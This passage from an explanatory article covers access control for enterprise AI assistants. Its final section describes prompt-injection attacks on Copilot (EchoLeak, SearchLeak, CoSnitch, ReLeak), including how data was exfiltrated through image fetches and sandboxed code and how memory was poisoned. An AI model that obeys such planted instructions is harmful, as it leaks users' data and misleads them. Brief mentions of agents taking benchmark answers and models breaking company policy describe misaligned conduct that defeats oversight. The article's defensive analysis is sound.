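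For most companies, it seems sensible to use managed access where the whole chain supports it, user consent where it doesn't, and a service account only for material open to all of the assistant's users. Personal keys are hard to recommend when managed access or user consent is available, because they carry broad permissions and stay valid for a long time.

### What a scope limits

A scope is a named permission attached to a token. The draft's main example has two, `chat.read` and `chat.history`. With a token, the assistant can do only what both the token's scopes and the user's own permissions allow. If the analyst can read and edit tickets but the token's only scope is for reading, the assistant can only read them. If the token has an editing scope but the analyst has no right to edit, the source system should still refuse the edit.

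Scopes are therefore the easiest way to keep a reporting assistant from changing anything, but they are also easy to set too broadly. In the draft's worked example for AI agents, the agent requests both `agent.read` and `agent.write`, and the identity provider grants both. An assistant that only answers questions should request only the read scope, and the administrator's policy should block the write scope in case someone later changes the assistant's configuration.

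Most scopes describe a kind of action rather than a set of records. The draft also supports more detailed requests, which can limit access to particular locations and types of data. One example permits reading chats only at the address where the chat system keeps its channels, and reading only messages from the chat history. A ticketing system could restrict the assistant to the IT support queue in the same way, if its vendor has built that in. The identity provider and the source system can each remove parts of such a request before approving it.

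### Token lifetime and revocation

Suppose the analyst leaves the company and an administrator disables their account at the identity provider. If the assistant connected to the ticketing system through an ordinary consent flow, the link between them is direct and, as Parecki and colleagues point out, invisible to the identity provider. The assistant may therefore be able to keep using its refresh token until someone withdraws the approval in the ticketing system itself.

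In the managed flow, the ticketing system should not issue a refresh token. When the access token expires, the assistant can present the same grant again if it is still valid, and otherwise has to return to the identity provider, which will now refuse. But the grant and the access token that already exist continue to work for a while. Unless the ticketing system also revokes them, the longest possible delay is

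**remaining access ≤ lifetime of the grant + lifetime of the access token**

In the draft's examples, which are not recommendations, the grant lasts five minutes and the access token 24 hours. The assistant could therefore read the former employee's tickets until about five past nine the next morning. With a ten-minute access token, it could read them for at most 15 minutes. It would then have to renew the token for each system up to 48 times in an eight-hour day, but it can usually do so without involving the user.

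A short lifetime also limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. For further protection, the draft allows the grant to be tied to a secret cryptographic key that only the assistant holds, so that presenting the grant requires proof of the key. This is optional, and an identity provider could ignore the assistant's request for it without reporting an error, so the draft advises the assistant to check that the grant is tied to the key.

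Revoking a token in the middle of a task creates a different problem. Suppose the assistant has looked up tickets for 40 of the 87 laptop users when an administrator revokes its token. If the ticketing system checks for revocation on every call, the remaining 47 lookups fail. If it checks only the signature and expiry time, they succeed. In both cases, the first 40 results remain in the model's input. The assistant's program should discard them or stop the task when it detects that access has ended. At a minimum, it must not report the 47 failed lookups as "no open ticket".

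Checking on every call can be fast. The authorization service that Dantuluri and Sundi built checks for revoked access each time and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop. In a real company, each check would usually also need a trip across the network, but that is still short compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

### Handing work to another agent

Some assistants divide a question among several agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools. For the laptop question, a lead agent might have one agent look up the update statuses and another look up the tickets. The ticket agent needs to read tickets, but it doesn't need a token for the staff directory or the device-management system.

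Dantuluri and Sundi modeled what they describe as common practice, in which the lead agent passes a single broad credential unchanged to every other agent. Their simulated company had 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. Over 2,000 random scenarios, an attacker who took over one agent could reach all 8,100 with the shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 when each task had a separate token with narrower permissions.

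The contrast follows almost directly from the design, because a credential that covers everything will reach everything. It doesn't estimate the risk at a real company. The two researchers also work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. Their look at existing software is more informative. They ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of these three popular toolkits for building agents narrows an agent's authority by default, so developers have to add this themselves.

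MCP does better but doesn't solve the problem. Under its July 2026 authorization rules, each token works for only one server, so a ticket agent can't use a ticketing token to query the directory. However, Dantuluri and Sundi found no rule in the specification that reduces permissions at each handover, and no record of which agent delegated to which.

The managed flow has a similar gap. Parecki and colleagues forbid an assistant from reusing one system's grant at another, so each further system requires a new grant or some other mechanism. Their draft also has an optional field for the agent acting on the user's behalf, but leaves the rules for that field to future work. One reason for caution is that a program could combine a valid user's token with the identity of an unrelated agent, making the agent seem to have more authority than it does. For now, the ticketing system's log may show the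 analyst and the assistant but not which of the assistant's agents made the request.

A fuller solution might resemble the service that Dantuluri and Sundi built, which issues a new token at each handover. The token covers only the subtask, expires soon and works only for the agent receiving it. An agent can reduce the permissions it passes on but never extend them. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it, so an administrator can cut off the lead agent and its helpers together. The protection depends on identifying each agent reliably. When the researchers let the attacker impersonate the agent that owned a stolen token, the token worked.

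### What a valid token leaves open

The assistant's token may not be the credential used to access the records. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* points out that an MCP server often stands in front of other resources, like databases and internal services. The managed flow can establish that the analyst is making the request, but the server may then query the inventory database with its own service account. This recreates the confused deputy problem one step later, where neither the identity provider nor the assistant can detect it. A company should therefore ask the supplier of each MCP server which identity the server uses for its own calls.

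Even when the assistant connects to every system as the analyst, its token usually permits far more than the question requires. During development, *SlackBench* (2026), a test of agents on workplace chat and code, gave agents a GitHub token that could also open the repository containing the reference answers. In rare cases, agents took the answers from that repository. Similarly, if the analyst may read tickets from all 1,200 laptop users, the assistant may too, although the question concerns only 87 of them.

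One remedy is to check the details of every call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes controlling which tools an agent has from deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. An audit of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit found that all of them control access to tools by default, but none authorizes individual calls. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A program called ScopeGate, placed between the model and the tool, blocked the identical call because the account was not on an approved list.

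The list worked because a merchant's legitimate accounts are known in advance. Mellafe Zuvic requires the operator to write such limits, take no part of them from a model's output, and keep them fixed throughout the conversation. These rules are good for security, but they don't fit the laptop question very well. The operator can decide beforehand that the assistant may read only the IT support queue, but can't list the 87 people whose tickets it needs, because the assistant discovers who they are partway through the task.

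There is no reliable test of whether a lookup serves the user's question. Siu and colleagues include this test among their conditions for a secure action, but they define it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate, for example by asking another language model to judge, which can also be wrong. In the meantime, a company can reduce excess access by giving the assistant narrow scopes and separate configurations for different teams, so that a question about laptops never runs with a token that can open HR cases.

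## Keeping answers within what the user may see

A token limits which systems the assistant can query for the analyst and what it can do there. Each record still has to be checked against the analyst's permissions before the model reads it, because a forbidden ticket in the model's input may be quoted in the answer or influence it, even if the model is instructed not to use it.

When the assistant runs live queries under the analyst's own token, the source system applies its own access rules. A central index stores records outside the source system, so it has to enforce a copy of those rules, which can go out of date.

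### Filtering a central index

The copied permissions are usually an access list, which names the users and groups that may open an item. *Copilot Connector Permissions* describes how this works in Therefore, a document-management product. When the connector uploads a document to Microsoft's index, it determines who may open the document and stores that list with it. Copilot then searches on behalf of the signed-in employee, and the index returns a document only if that employee is on its list.

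Software can check a user's permissions before or after the search. The documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source permission service, describes both methods. In the first, the program gets the list of documents the user may open and searches only those. In the second, it fetches candidate documents, checks with the service whether the user may view each one, and passes only the permitted ones to the model.

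Filtering afterwards can use up-to-the-minute permissions, but it may leave the model with too little to read. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of how to hide suspect documents in an index, gives the exact condition. Suppose the model should receive *k* passages and the search fetches α times as many. The filter leaves fewer than *k* when the forbidden share of those candidates exceeds

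**1 − 1/α**

If *k* is 20 and α is 3, the search fetches 60 candidates and returns fewer than 20 passages when more than 40 candidates are forbidden. For an analyst who may read 60,000 of 100,000 tickets, on average 40% of the candidates would be forbidden, which leaves more than enough. But forbidden tickets tend to cluster by subject. On a question about pay, 90% of the nearest tickets might belong to HR, and the model would get six passages instead of 20, with no sign that any were missing. The search would have to fetch 200 candidates to leave 20.

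Filtering beforehand avoids this, but it slows searches or takes more storage. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) compares the two extreme designs. A single shared index stores everything once, but each search has to skip the vectors that the user may not read. A separate index for every combination of roles makes searching easy, but it stores a document shared by *m* roles *m* times. A company with ten roles could have as many as 1,023 combinations, so practical designs fall between the two.

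Filtering by permission, whether before or after the search, is far better than not filtering. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports tests on assistants' stored memories. Without permission rules, 82% of 100,000 model inputs contained at least one forbidden item, while none of 380,000 inputs did with either kind of filter. Filtering before ranking also found more of the material that users were entitled to than the unfiltered search did, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. It did no better than filtering afterwards, but each test had only eight distracting items and the later filter could check 20 items, so it never ran short of permitted ones.

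*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a much worse figure for filtering after the search: Namboothiri (2026) found that this method exposed unauthorized material in 86.1% of basic queries. The two results probably measure exposure at different points. A filter that runs after the search brings forbidden passages into the assistant's program before discarding them, and they may end up in a log or cache there even if the model never reads them. When a vendor promises no unauthorized retrieval, a buyer should ask at what point in the process the vendor measured it.

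The filter also protects only against people who use the assistant. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), software can turn a stored vector back into most of its original text, so anyone who can read the vector database can recover much of the documents' text. Early releases of several such databases had no authentication at all.

### How copied permissions go wrong

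Suppose a manager moves a ticket about a disciplinary case into a restricted queue at 10 a.m. The ticketing system immediately blocks other IT staff from opening it. If the index doesn't update its permissions until midnight, they can still find the ticket through the assistant for another 14 hours.

Microsoft warns that changes to permissions may take up to 24 hours to appear in Copilot. For most of its connectors, permissions used to update only during a full crawl, a complete rereading of the source that ran once a day by default. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), a roadmap entry, describes more frequent updates, which the company marked as launched in October 2026. But according to Microsoft's instructions for the ServiceNow ticket connector, only full crawls update permissions, so administrators should check what their own connector does. Simpplr,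 a rival search product, has a shorter delay, updating permissions from ServiceNow every hour and content every four hours.

Group permissions are hard to index correctly because groups can contain other groups. If a patching report is open to the IT group, which contains the security group, which contains the analyst, the analyst can't find the report unless the index follows the membership through both levels. The connector also has to match each account in the source system to a company sign-in, and Microsoft lists failed matches as one reason a user may be missing from an item's permissions. In Microsoft's index, a denial overrides any permission to view an item, so one wrong group membership can hide the item from someone who has access through other groups.

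Some access rules can't be converted into a list. ServiceNow lets a company use a script to decide who may read a help article, and Microsoft tells administrators to look for such scripts before connecting the articles, because the scripts need a more advanced setup. With the simple setup, an article that has a complicated "cannot read" rule may be marked "Deny all", so it is in the index but no one can see it.

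The gap is wider for tickets, because Microsoft's ticket connector can't read ServiceNow's access rules for any of them. The administrator has to approximate the rules, using either fields such as who opened the ticket and who is handling it, or roles such as "itil", which support staff usually have. If access depends on the fields, an analyst who neither opened nor handled any of the tickets will see none, and the answer to the laptop question will show all 87 laptops as having no ticket. If access depends on the role, everyone who has it may see tickets that ServiceNow would have withheld. The connector also leaves out comments and attachments, which may be the only places that contain a laptop's serial number.

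A setting called "Everyone" skips permissions entirely, and Microsoft advises against choosing it except for a test in an isolated environment.

Employees complain when they can't find something they need, but rarely about seeing too much, which they may not notice. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the copied permissions are right. Microsoft's index browser lets an administrator look up a single item and check whether a named employee can see it. Tests before release should run the same check across many items and employees.

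### Checking a database query before it runs

An access list on each document doesn't help much when the answer is a number. The count of unpatched laptops comes from many rows, and the analyst may be entitled to see only some of them. Ahmed divides the decision into three checks:

- The entity check asks whether the user may see this particular customer, employee or device. The analyst might be allowed to see every laptop except the directors'.
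- The data check asks whether the user's role covers the business area. The analyst may query device management and IT support, but not HR cases.
- The field check asks which columns to mask. The analyst needs a laptop's serial number, but not the home address to which the company shipped it.

The program can look up the analyst's rights while the model is still interpreting the question, but it can't finish the checks until the model has identified the people and systems involved. Ahmed then enforces the rights again when the query runs, so that nothing the model writes can return data the analyst may not see. A database can do this by adding its own condition to every query. For example, when the model writes a query to count laptops without the update, the database excludes the directors' machines. If 87 laptops lack the update and three of them belong to directors, the analyst gets a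 count of 84.

The field check has to cover filtering, sorting and grouping as well as display, because a query can reveal information from a column that is masked in the output. For example, a user who asks which colleagues in their department earn more than $100,000 gets a list of names without salaries, but still learns whether each person earns more than that amount.

All three checks belong in ordinary code, outside the model. Ahmed argues that if the model decides what a user may see, every change to its prompt could introduce a security fault. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that made this decision, giving them database questions along with the user's role and trying prompting, a separate verification step and extra training. Verification made the refusals more precise, but models that leaked less also tended to refuse more questions they should have answered.

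*ARBITER* (2025) compares a model-run filter for documents with a fixed one. The fixed filter had an F1 score of 93–94% and the model-run filter 83–89%, depending on the model. Some of the fixed filter's errors were unrelated to permissions and occurred because the search missed relevant documents or the answering model produced sensitive content from its own knowledge. The model-run filter lets an administrator describe a role in plain language. The models tested are old, and current ones would very likely do better, but a fixed rule also has the advantage of giving the same decision however the user words the question.

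A fixed rule depends on accurate labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites work in which a retrieval defense became vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong. It also cites a confidentiality filter whose recall fell to 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

### What the 21-question study measured

Ahmed's small test with invented questions is the most direct evidence for this design. It used two data stores, one for operations and one for compliance. A separate program worked out the correct outcome for each question from the written policy and hand-checked queries.

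| Measure | Direct design | Design with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | 43% | 95% |
| Correct, on questions both answered | 90% | 90% |
| Access violations | 7 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong answers | 8 | 0 |
| Refused when it should have | 0% | 100% |
| Failures traced to the right step | 33% | 100% |

These figures fit a test of 21 questions, with ten to answer and eleven to refuse or query. The direct design got nine of the ten right and all eleven of the others wrong, for a score of 9 out of 21, or 43%. The design with checks got the same nine right and all eleven of the others, for a score of 20 out of 21.

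The direct design could not refuse questions, so it was bound to fail those eleven. The size of the improvement therefore mostly reflects how many such questions Ahmed chose to include. With five instead of eleven, the direct design would have got 9 out of 15 right, or 60%. Most questions at a real company are probably legitimate, so the gap in overall accuracy could be smaller still, although a few access violations might matter more than overall accuracy.

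The finding of zero violations also rests on only 21 questions. An assistant that broke the rules 13% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of answering all 21 without a violation. The test also supplied the interpretation of each question, so it skipped the step where a language model is most likely to pass the wrong person or system to the access checks.

### When only part of a question is permitted

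Suppose nine of the 87 laptops belong to the legal department, whose tickets the analyst can't read. The assistant finds open tickets for 31 of the other 78. If it treats the nine as having no ticket, it will report that 56 laptops have none, when the true number could be from 47 to 56. A better answer would be that 31 laptops have open tickets, 47 have none, and the assistant could not check the other nine.

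Ahmed's three options (refusing, giving a partial answer with an explanation, or asking the user to narrow the question) suit different requests. A partial list is still useful, and a partial count can be given as a range, but a partial ranking may be worthless. If the analyst asks which department has the most open tickets and one department is hidden, the assistant can't answer. It could offer to narrow the question to the departments the analyst can see, which it can rank in full.

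The assistant's program should keep track of what it could not check, rather than relying on the model to do so. A refused lookup and a successful lookup that found nothing can both appear as the same empty result in the model's input.

### Refusals that reveal what exists

An assistant can reveal that confidential information exists by refusing to discuss it. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), from Office365ITPros, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, describes a test of a rule that keeps Copilot away from confidential messages. The tester sent an email labeled confidential about a fictitious Project Bunny and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because it was sensitive. Nothing leaked, because the tester had written the email. If a colleague had asked,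 the same reply would have confirmed that Project Bunny exists and that someone considers it sensitive.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper about assistants with long-term memory, proposes a rule for this. The company lists the internal outcomes that a user must not be able to tell apart, such as "no record found" and "record withheld". For any two outcomes *d*₁ and *d*₂ on the list, the user has to see the same thing:

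**view(*d*₁) = view(*d*₂)**

The assistant can still give the honest partial answer about the nine lawyers if the notice depends on the user's rights and not on what the search found. The notice "I can't check tickets for legal staff" should appear for every lawyer's laptop, whether or not there is a ticket. The analyst then learns only that a restriction exists, which is rarely a secret. If the notice appeared only for the lawyers who had a ticket, it would reveal who had one, which is what the restriction was supposed to hide.

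Sometimes the existence of a restriction is also secret, as with a planned takeover that only six people know about. The assistant then has to respond as it would if the project did not exist. It can truthfully say in either case that it found nothing it can show, but it should not say that there is no such project, since that could be false. Both replies should also take about the same time, because a consistent delay in one case would hint at whether the project exists.

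If the assistant gives the same vague reply whether a record is restricted or doesn't exist, an honest user, such as an analyst, can't tell whether to request access or stop looking. For most business records, that is a good reason for the assistant to say that a restriction exists and to keep identical replies for the few subjects that need them.

### Permitted facts that add up to a secret

Suppose an IT technician is allowed to read the routine tickets for collecting laptops. If the assistant reports that 14 people in the same department have a collection date of February 28, the technician learns about a layoff, even though no single ticket revealed it and every permission check was correct.

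People who handle classified information call this the mosaic effect. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states the problem formally. A user has permission to read *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ⱼ, and the assistant combines them into a result *r*:

***f*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ⱼ) → *r***

An access list can't settle whether the user may see the answer *r*, because *r* doesn't exist as a record until the assistant writes it. The function *f* is also a neural network whose behavior no one has formally specified. The paper calls the problem unsolved in the general case, and a review of 89 sources by Surapani and colleagues also lists limits on aggregation among the main gaps in agent authorization.

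Databases had a version of this problem long before language models. Suppose a manager may see average salaries but not individual ones. The average for a team of eight is $70,000, and the average for the seven who joined before June is $68,000. The totals are $560,000 and $476,000, so the manager can work out that the newcomer earns $84,000. A rule that every average must cover at least five people would allow both queries.

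An assistant makes such combinations easier because it collects the pieces itself, often for a user who didn't intend to combine them. People can also combine pieces on purpose. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an attack that split a request into harmless-looking subtasks and got past the policy in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) gives an example in which several agents each release a seemingly harmless detail. Together, the details reveal that a named man is monitoring himself for a heart condition he hasn't been diagnosed with.

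Many questions, including the one about laptops, can be answered only by linking records about people, so the simplest safeguard, banning such links, would leave them unanswered. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports this difficulty in experiments where agents worked out who people were from details that were not individually identifying. Safeguards reduced the risk but could also make the agents worse at legitimate tasks.

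Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, propose keeping restrictions attached to information as it passes between agents. In their example, a log entry describes a bug fix in Project Titan, a secret project. One agent summarizes it as a fix in a "flagship project", and another shortens that to "improved login security", which a filter searching for the word "Titan" would miss. In their system, each message carries a signed token that points back to its source and lists the restrictions, and a summary inherits every restriction on the information that went into it.

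The system scored an F1 of 0.95 on 200 scenarios that Wu and Gong wrote, compared with 0.85 for a filter based on prompting a model. These scores are less impressive than they look because 160 of the scenarios were violations, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.89. In a more worrying experiment, they put eight leading models to work as agents for different departments, with no outside enforcement of company policy, and the models broke it in 14% to 98% of cases.

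A company can copy the most useful part of this idea without building the whole system. An answer that draws on a confidential document should carry the same label, so that later filters treat it as confidential. The company can also block the few combinations of data it already knows to be dangerous, such as equipment returns grouped by department and date, but it can't list every dangerous combination in advance.

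### Oversharing

Every check described so far compares a request with the permissions on record. If those permissions are too broad, the assistant can show people files they should not see, even when the checks work correctly.

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a Fortune article, starts with a comedy sketch in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, told John, without giving figures, of many cases in which agents had revealed important information to employees who should not have had access to it.

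Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view. Microsoft nevertheless calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying it, because people often have permission to view far more than anyone intended. For example, someone may share a site with the whole company to save time, create a link that works for anybody, or add a contractor to a group that no one reviews for years. SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage and sharing system, also uses its most permissive sharing settings by default. Enforcing permissions correctly therefore doesn't keep Copilot from answering with files that an employee can open but the company didn't mean them to.

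Those files were exposed before the assistant was introduced. Bargury says they matter more now because companies had relied on their being tedious to find. An employee could have found the restructuring plan by searching for long enough, but few people would have bothered, and an agent doesn't get tired. The sketch also illustrates a second change that seems at least as important, which is that users can come across files they weren't looking for, as Brenda did. Ordinary search requires some idea of what to look for, but an assistant that searches by meaning can bring up a layoff plan in reply to a question about goals.

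Two surveys suggest that the problem is widespread, though both come from companies that sell Microsoft 365 management tools. Syskit surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 governance at American and British organizations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 76% of the organizations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% of respondents had thoroughly reviewed permissions first. About 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff.

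In the same Syskit survey, 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour, and 55% would need a day or more. The survey also found that 90% had a confirmed or suspected incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years. That figure is less useful because only 39% had a confirmed incident, and the question wasn't limited to incidents involving AI.

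CoreView's survey found that two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, describes the respondents as security leaders but gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how reliable the figure is. The survey result doesn't contradict Syskit's 76%, because a company can run a pilot and still postpone the full launch.

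### Cleaning up permissions

The cleanup starts with finding the sites that too many people can open. Microsoft offers several SharePoint reports for this. One lists the 100 sites where people shared the most content with the entire organization in the past 28 days, so it will miss a salary spreadsheet that someone shared with everyone in 2019 and nobody has touched since. For that, the administrator needs the report on the current permissions of every site. A good report also counts the members of each group, and each person only once, because a site with three names on its list can look private even when one of them is a group of 4,000 people.

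For a pilot, Microsoft suggests starting with the 100 most visited sites and giving the first users access only to low-risk content. This sensibly limits the work, but popular sites aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. The file in the sketch would probably have been on a site with very few visitors.

Next, the site's owner, rather than the IT department, usually has to decide who should have access. Many sites have no owner. In Syskit's survey, 47% of respondents named such orphaned sites, teams and groups as a key concern. Microsoft recommends setting a minimum number of owners per site and regularly asking them to confirm the members, permissions and sharing settings. For a sensitive site, the administrator can also limit access to one named group. This restriction overrides every older permission and link.

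Reviews like these can take months. In the meantime, the administrator can use Restricted Content Discovery to keep a risky site out of company-wide search and Copilot. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* states that this leaves permissions unchanged, so anyone who could open a file before still can. The restriction doesn't stop Copilot from summarizing a document that the user already has open, and on a site with more than 500,000 items it may take over a week to take effect. Microsoft also warns against overusing it, since Copilot gives worse answers when it has less to search.

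Until recently, a file on a restricted site could still turn up in an employee's Copilot results if that employee had viewed, edited or shared it. Office365ITPros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced a fix in July 2026 and was deploying it in August. A company that tested the restriction before the fix should test it again.

Labels protect individual files and messages wherever they are. An employee or a program marks an item "Confidential", and a data loss prevention policy (a rule about what may happen to sensitive content) bars Copilot from processing items with that mark. This helps when someone saves a confidential file to an ordinary site, but only if the file has a label.

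Finally, the administrator repeats the assessment regularly (Microsoft's guidance is every 30 days) because employees keep creating sites and sharing links. This also helps to catch controls that have stopped working.

### The Copilot error of February 2026

In early 2026, the rule that should have kept Copilot away from email labeled confidential failed for about three weeks or more. Customers reported the problem on January 21. Microsoft issued an alert on February 3, attributing the problem to a code error that let Copilot Chat pick up these messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10, according to Office365ITPros. The Stack reports that the alert went largely unnoticed until the press covered it two weeks later, possibly because Microsoft had blandly described the problem as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages".

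In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that the error involved messages the user had written and gave no one access to information they weren't already authorized to see. The error did not affect inboxes, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent message presumably includes the thread below it, which contains other people's emails.

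It was still a failure, because a company may label a message to keep AI systems from processing it, perhaps under a contract with a client. A summary can also reach more people than the original, since an employee may paste it into a document that has no label. TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's incident notices omitted when the defect began, how many organizations it affected and how many emails Copilot processed.

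The permissions were correct throughout and the message was labeled, so the only fault was in the software that was supposed to act on the label. An administrator who checked the settings would have found nothing wrong, but asking Copilot about a labeled message in Sent Items would have exposed the fault in a minute. Office365ITPros makes the same point about Microsoft, which apparently could easily have tested that folder before release.

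## Instructions hidden in tickets, emails and documents

An assistant can pass company records to an outsider even when all permissions are correct and the software enforces them. The model receives the analyst's question, the assistant's rules and the text of any tickets as one continuous input, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. It may therefore follow ticket text that is worded as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

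Outsiders can put text into many of the systems an assistant reads. Anyone can email an employee, many help desks turn incoming email into tickets, and suppliers and customers often work in shared files. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both something the assistant has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. They describe prompt injection as a way of borrowing authority. The attacker has no account, but the assistant follows the attacker's instructions with the user's permissions. Delegated access doesn't prevent this form of the confused deputy problem, because the attacker wants to use those same permissions.

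### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, calls the three conditions that make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The assistant in the laptop example can easily meet all three conditions.

The assistant can read the update status of 1,200 laptops, their users' names and the IT tickets. A list of 87 machines that lack a security update, with a name and email address for each, would be very useful to someone planning a break-in. The help desk accepts email from outside the company, so a stranger can open a ticket containing an instruction for the assistant. When the analyst asks which laptops have open tickets, the assistant may read the stranger's ticket along with the rest.

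The risk of data leaking out is easier to overlook because this assistant only reads and reports, but its answers can leak data through web addresses. If an answer includes an image from an outsider's server, the analyst's browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, and the server can record the whole address, including any company data that the model put in it. An assistant that can open web pages can leak data in a similar way.

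No permission check fails, because the analyst is entitled to see the laptops and the tickets, and the token covers both. Narrow token scopes reduce what such an attack can reach, and oversharing increases it.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft, but not every harm. Even if no data can leave the company, instructions hidden in a ticket could still lead the assistant to report that an unpatched laptop is up to date.

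### Four attacks on Copilot

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security companies published several attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants, including EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. Researchers developed all four, Microsoft fixed the flaws, and the attacks are not known to have been used outside research.

On June 11, 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Fortune (2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim didn't have to click on anything. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attacker only had to send an email. If the recipient later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve that email, Copilot could follow the instructions inside. Everything in the model's input was at risk of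 being leaked, including the chat history and any files or messages Copilot had fetched.

Aim had reported the flaw in January 2025, and the fix was in place by the time the flaw was disclosed, according to Willison. Microsoft confirmed to the finders that the flaw had affected no customers. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

The email got past several safeguards in a row, including a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links, and a list of approved sites from which the page may load content (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Ravia's team also got Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it cited, so an employee who checked the citations would have found no trace of it.

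In June 2026, the security company Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed one click from the victim. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address and contained the attacker's instruction (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). When the victim clicked it, Copilot's enterprise search searched everything the victim could open in email, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive, and data from the results went to the attacker. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is dated June 4, and TechRadar reported that Microsoft patched the flaw that month. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation.

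Two safeguards failed in SearchLeak because of how they were designed. Copilot made its response harmless only after finishing it, but the browser displayed the response and loaded its images as it arrived. The page accepted images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which would fetch an outside address on request and so passed the data on.

CoSnitch affected a different product, the consumer assistant Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes data leaving enterprises, but Microsoft lists the affected product as "Copilot Web", so the case is weaker evidence about Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack also needed one click. It put at risk the user's past chats and Copilot's stored memories, as well as Gmail, Google Drive, calendars and OneDrive if the user had connected them. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed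 it about eight months later, on August 18, 2026. Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Varonis has seen no evidence of its use in real attacks.

Varonis also found that a web page could plant an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. The instruction remained after a password change and affected later conversations until the user deleted it. In one test, the researchers planted the claim that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. For someone who uses an assistant to track missing security updates, such a false claim could be worse than data theft, and the attacker doesn't need a way to send data out.

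The team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published ReLeak on December 3, 2026. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, none of which needs a click. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three began with an unread email, which Copilot retrieved when the employee asked an ordinary work question. They differed in how the data left:

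- One used an image that Bing fetched. Microsoft fixed this on November 15.
- Another used a document that Copilot saved and Microsoft's background software later processed. Microsoft fixed this on November 11.
- The most direct used program code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have had no network access. Microsoft fixed this on September 17.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists work emails, chats and files among the data that Copilot can read. Cato reported the flaws behind these attacks between July 29 and August 20, and knows of no real attacks that used them.

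Data left through Bing in both SearchLeak and ReLeak, so the June fix evidently didn't close every route through it. Microsoft appears to have been closing routes one at a time while giving Copilot new abilities, such as saving files and running code, that opened more. Other companies have the problem too. Varonis has reported a one-click leak, which it calls RovoBlast, in Atlassian's assistant.

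No attacks using these flaws are known, but that is only partly reassuring. In CoSnitch, the request that carried the data looked like Copilot's request for any other web page, so a customer's security tools would probably have missed it. Microsoft can see more than its customers can, so its statements are better evidence than the absence of reports from the finders. The finders all sell security products and have an interest in making the flaws sound alarming, but Microsoft fixed every flaw.

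### Why filters for hostile text are not enough

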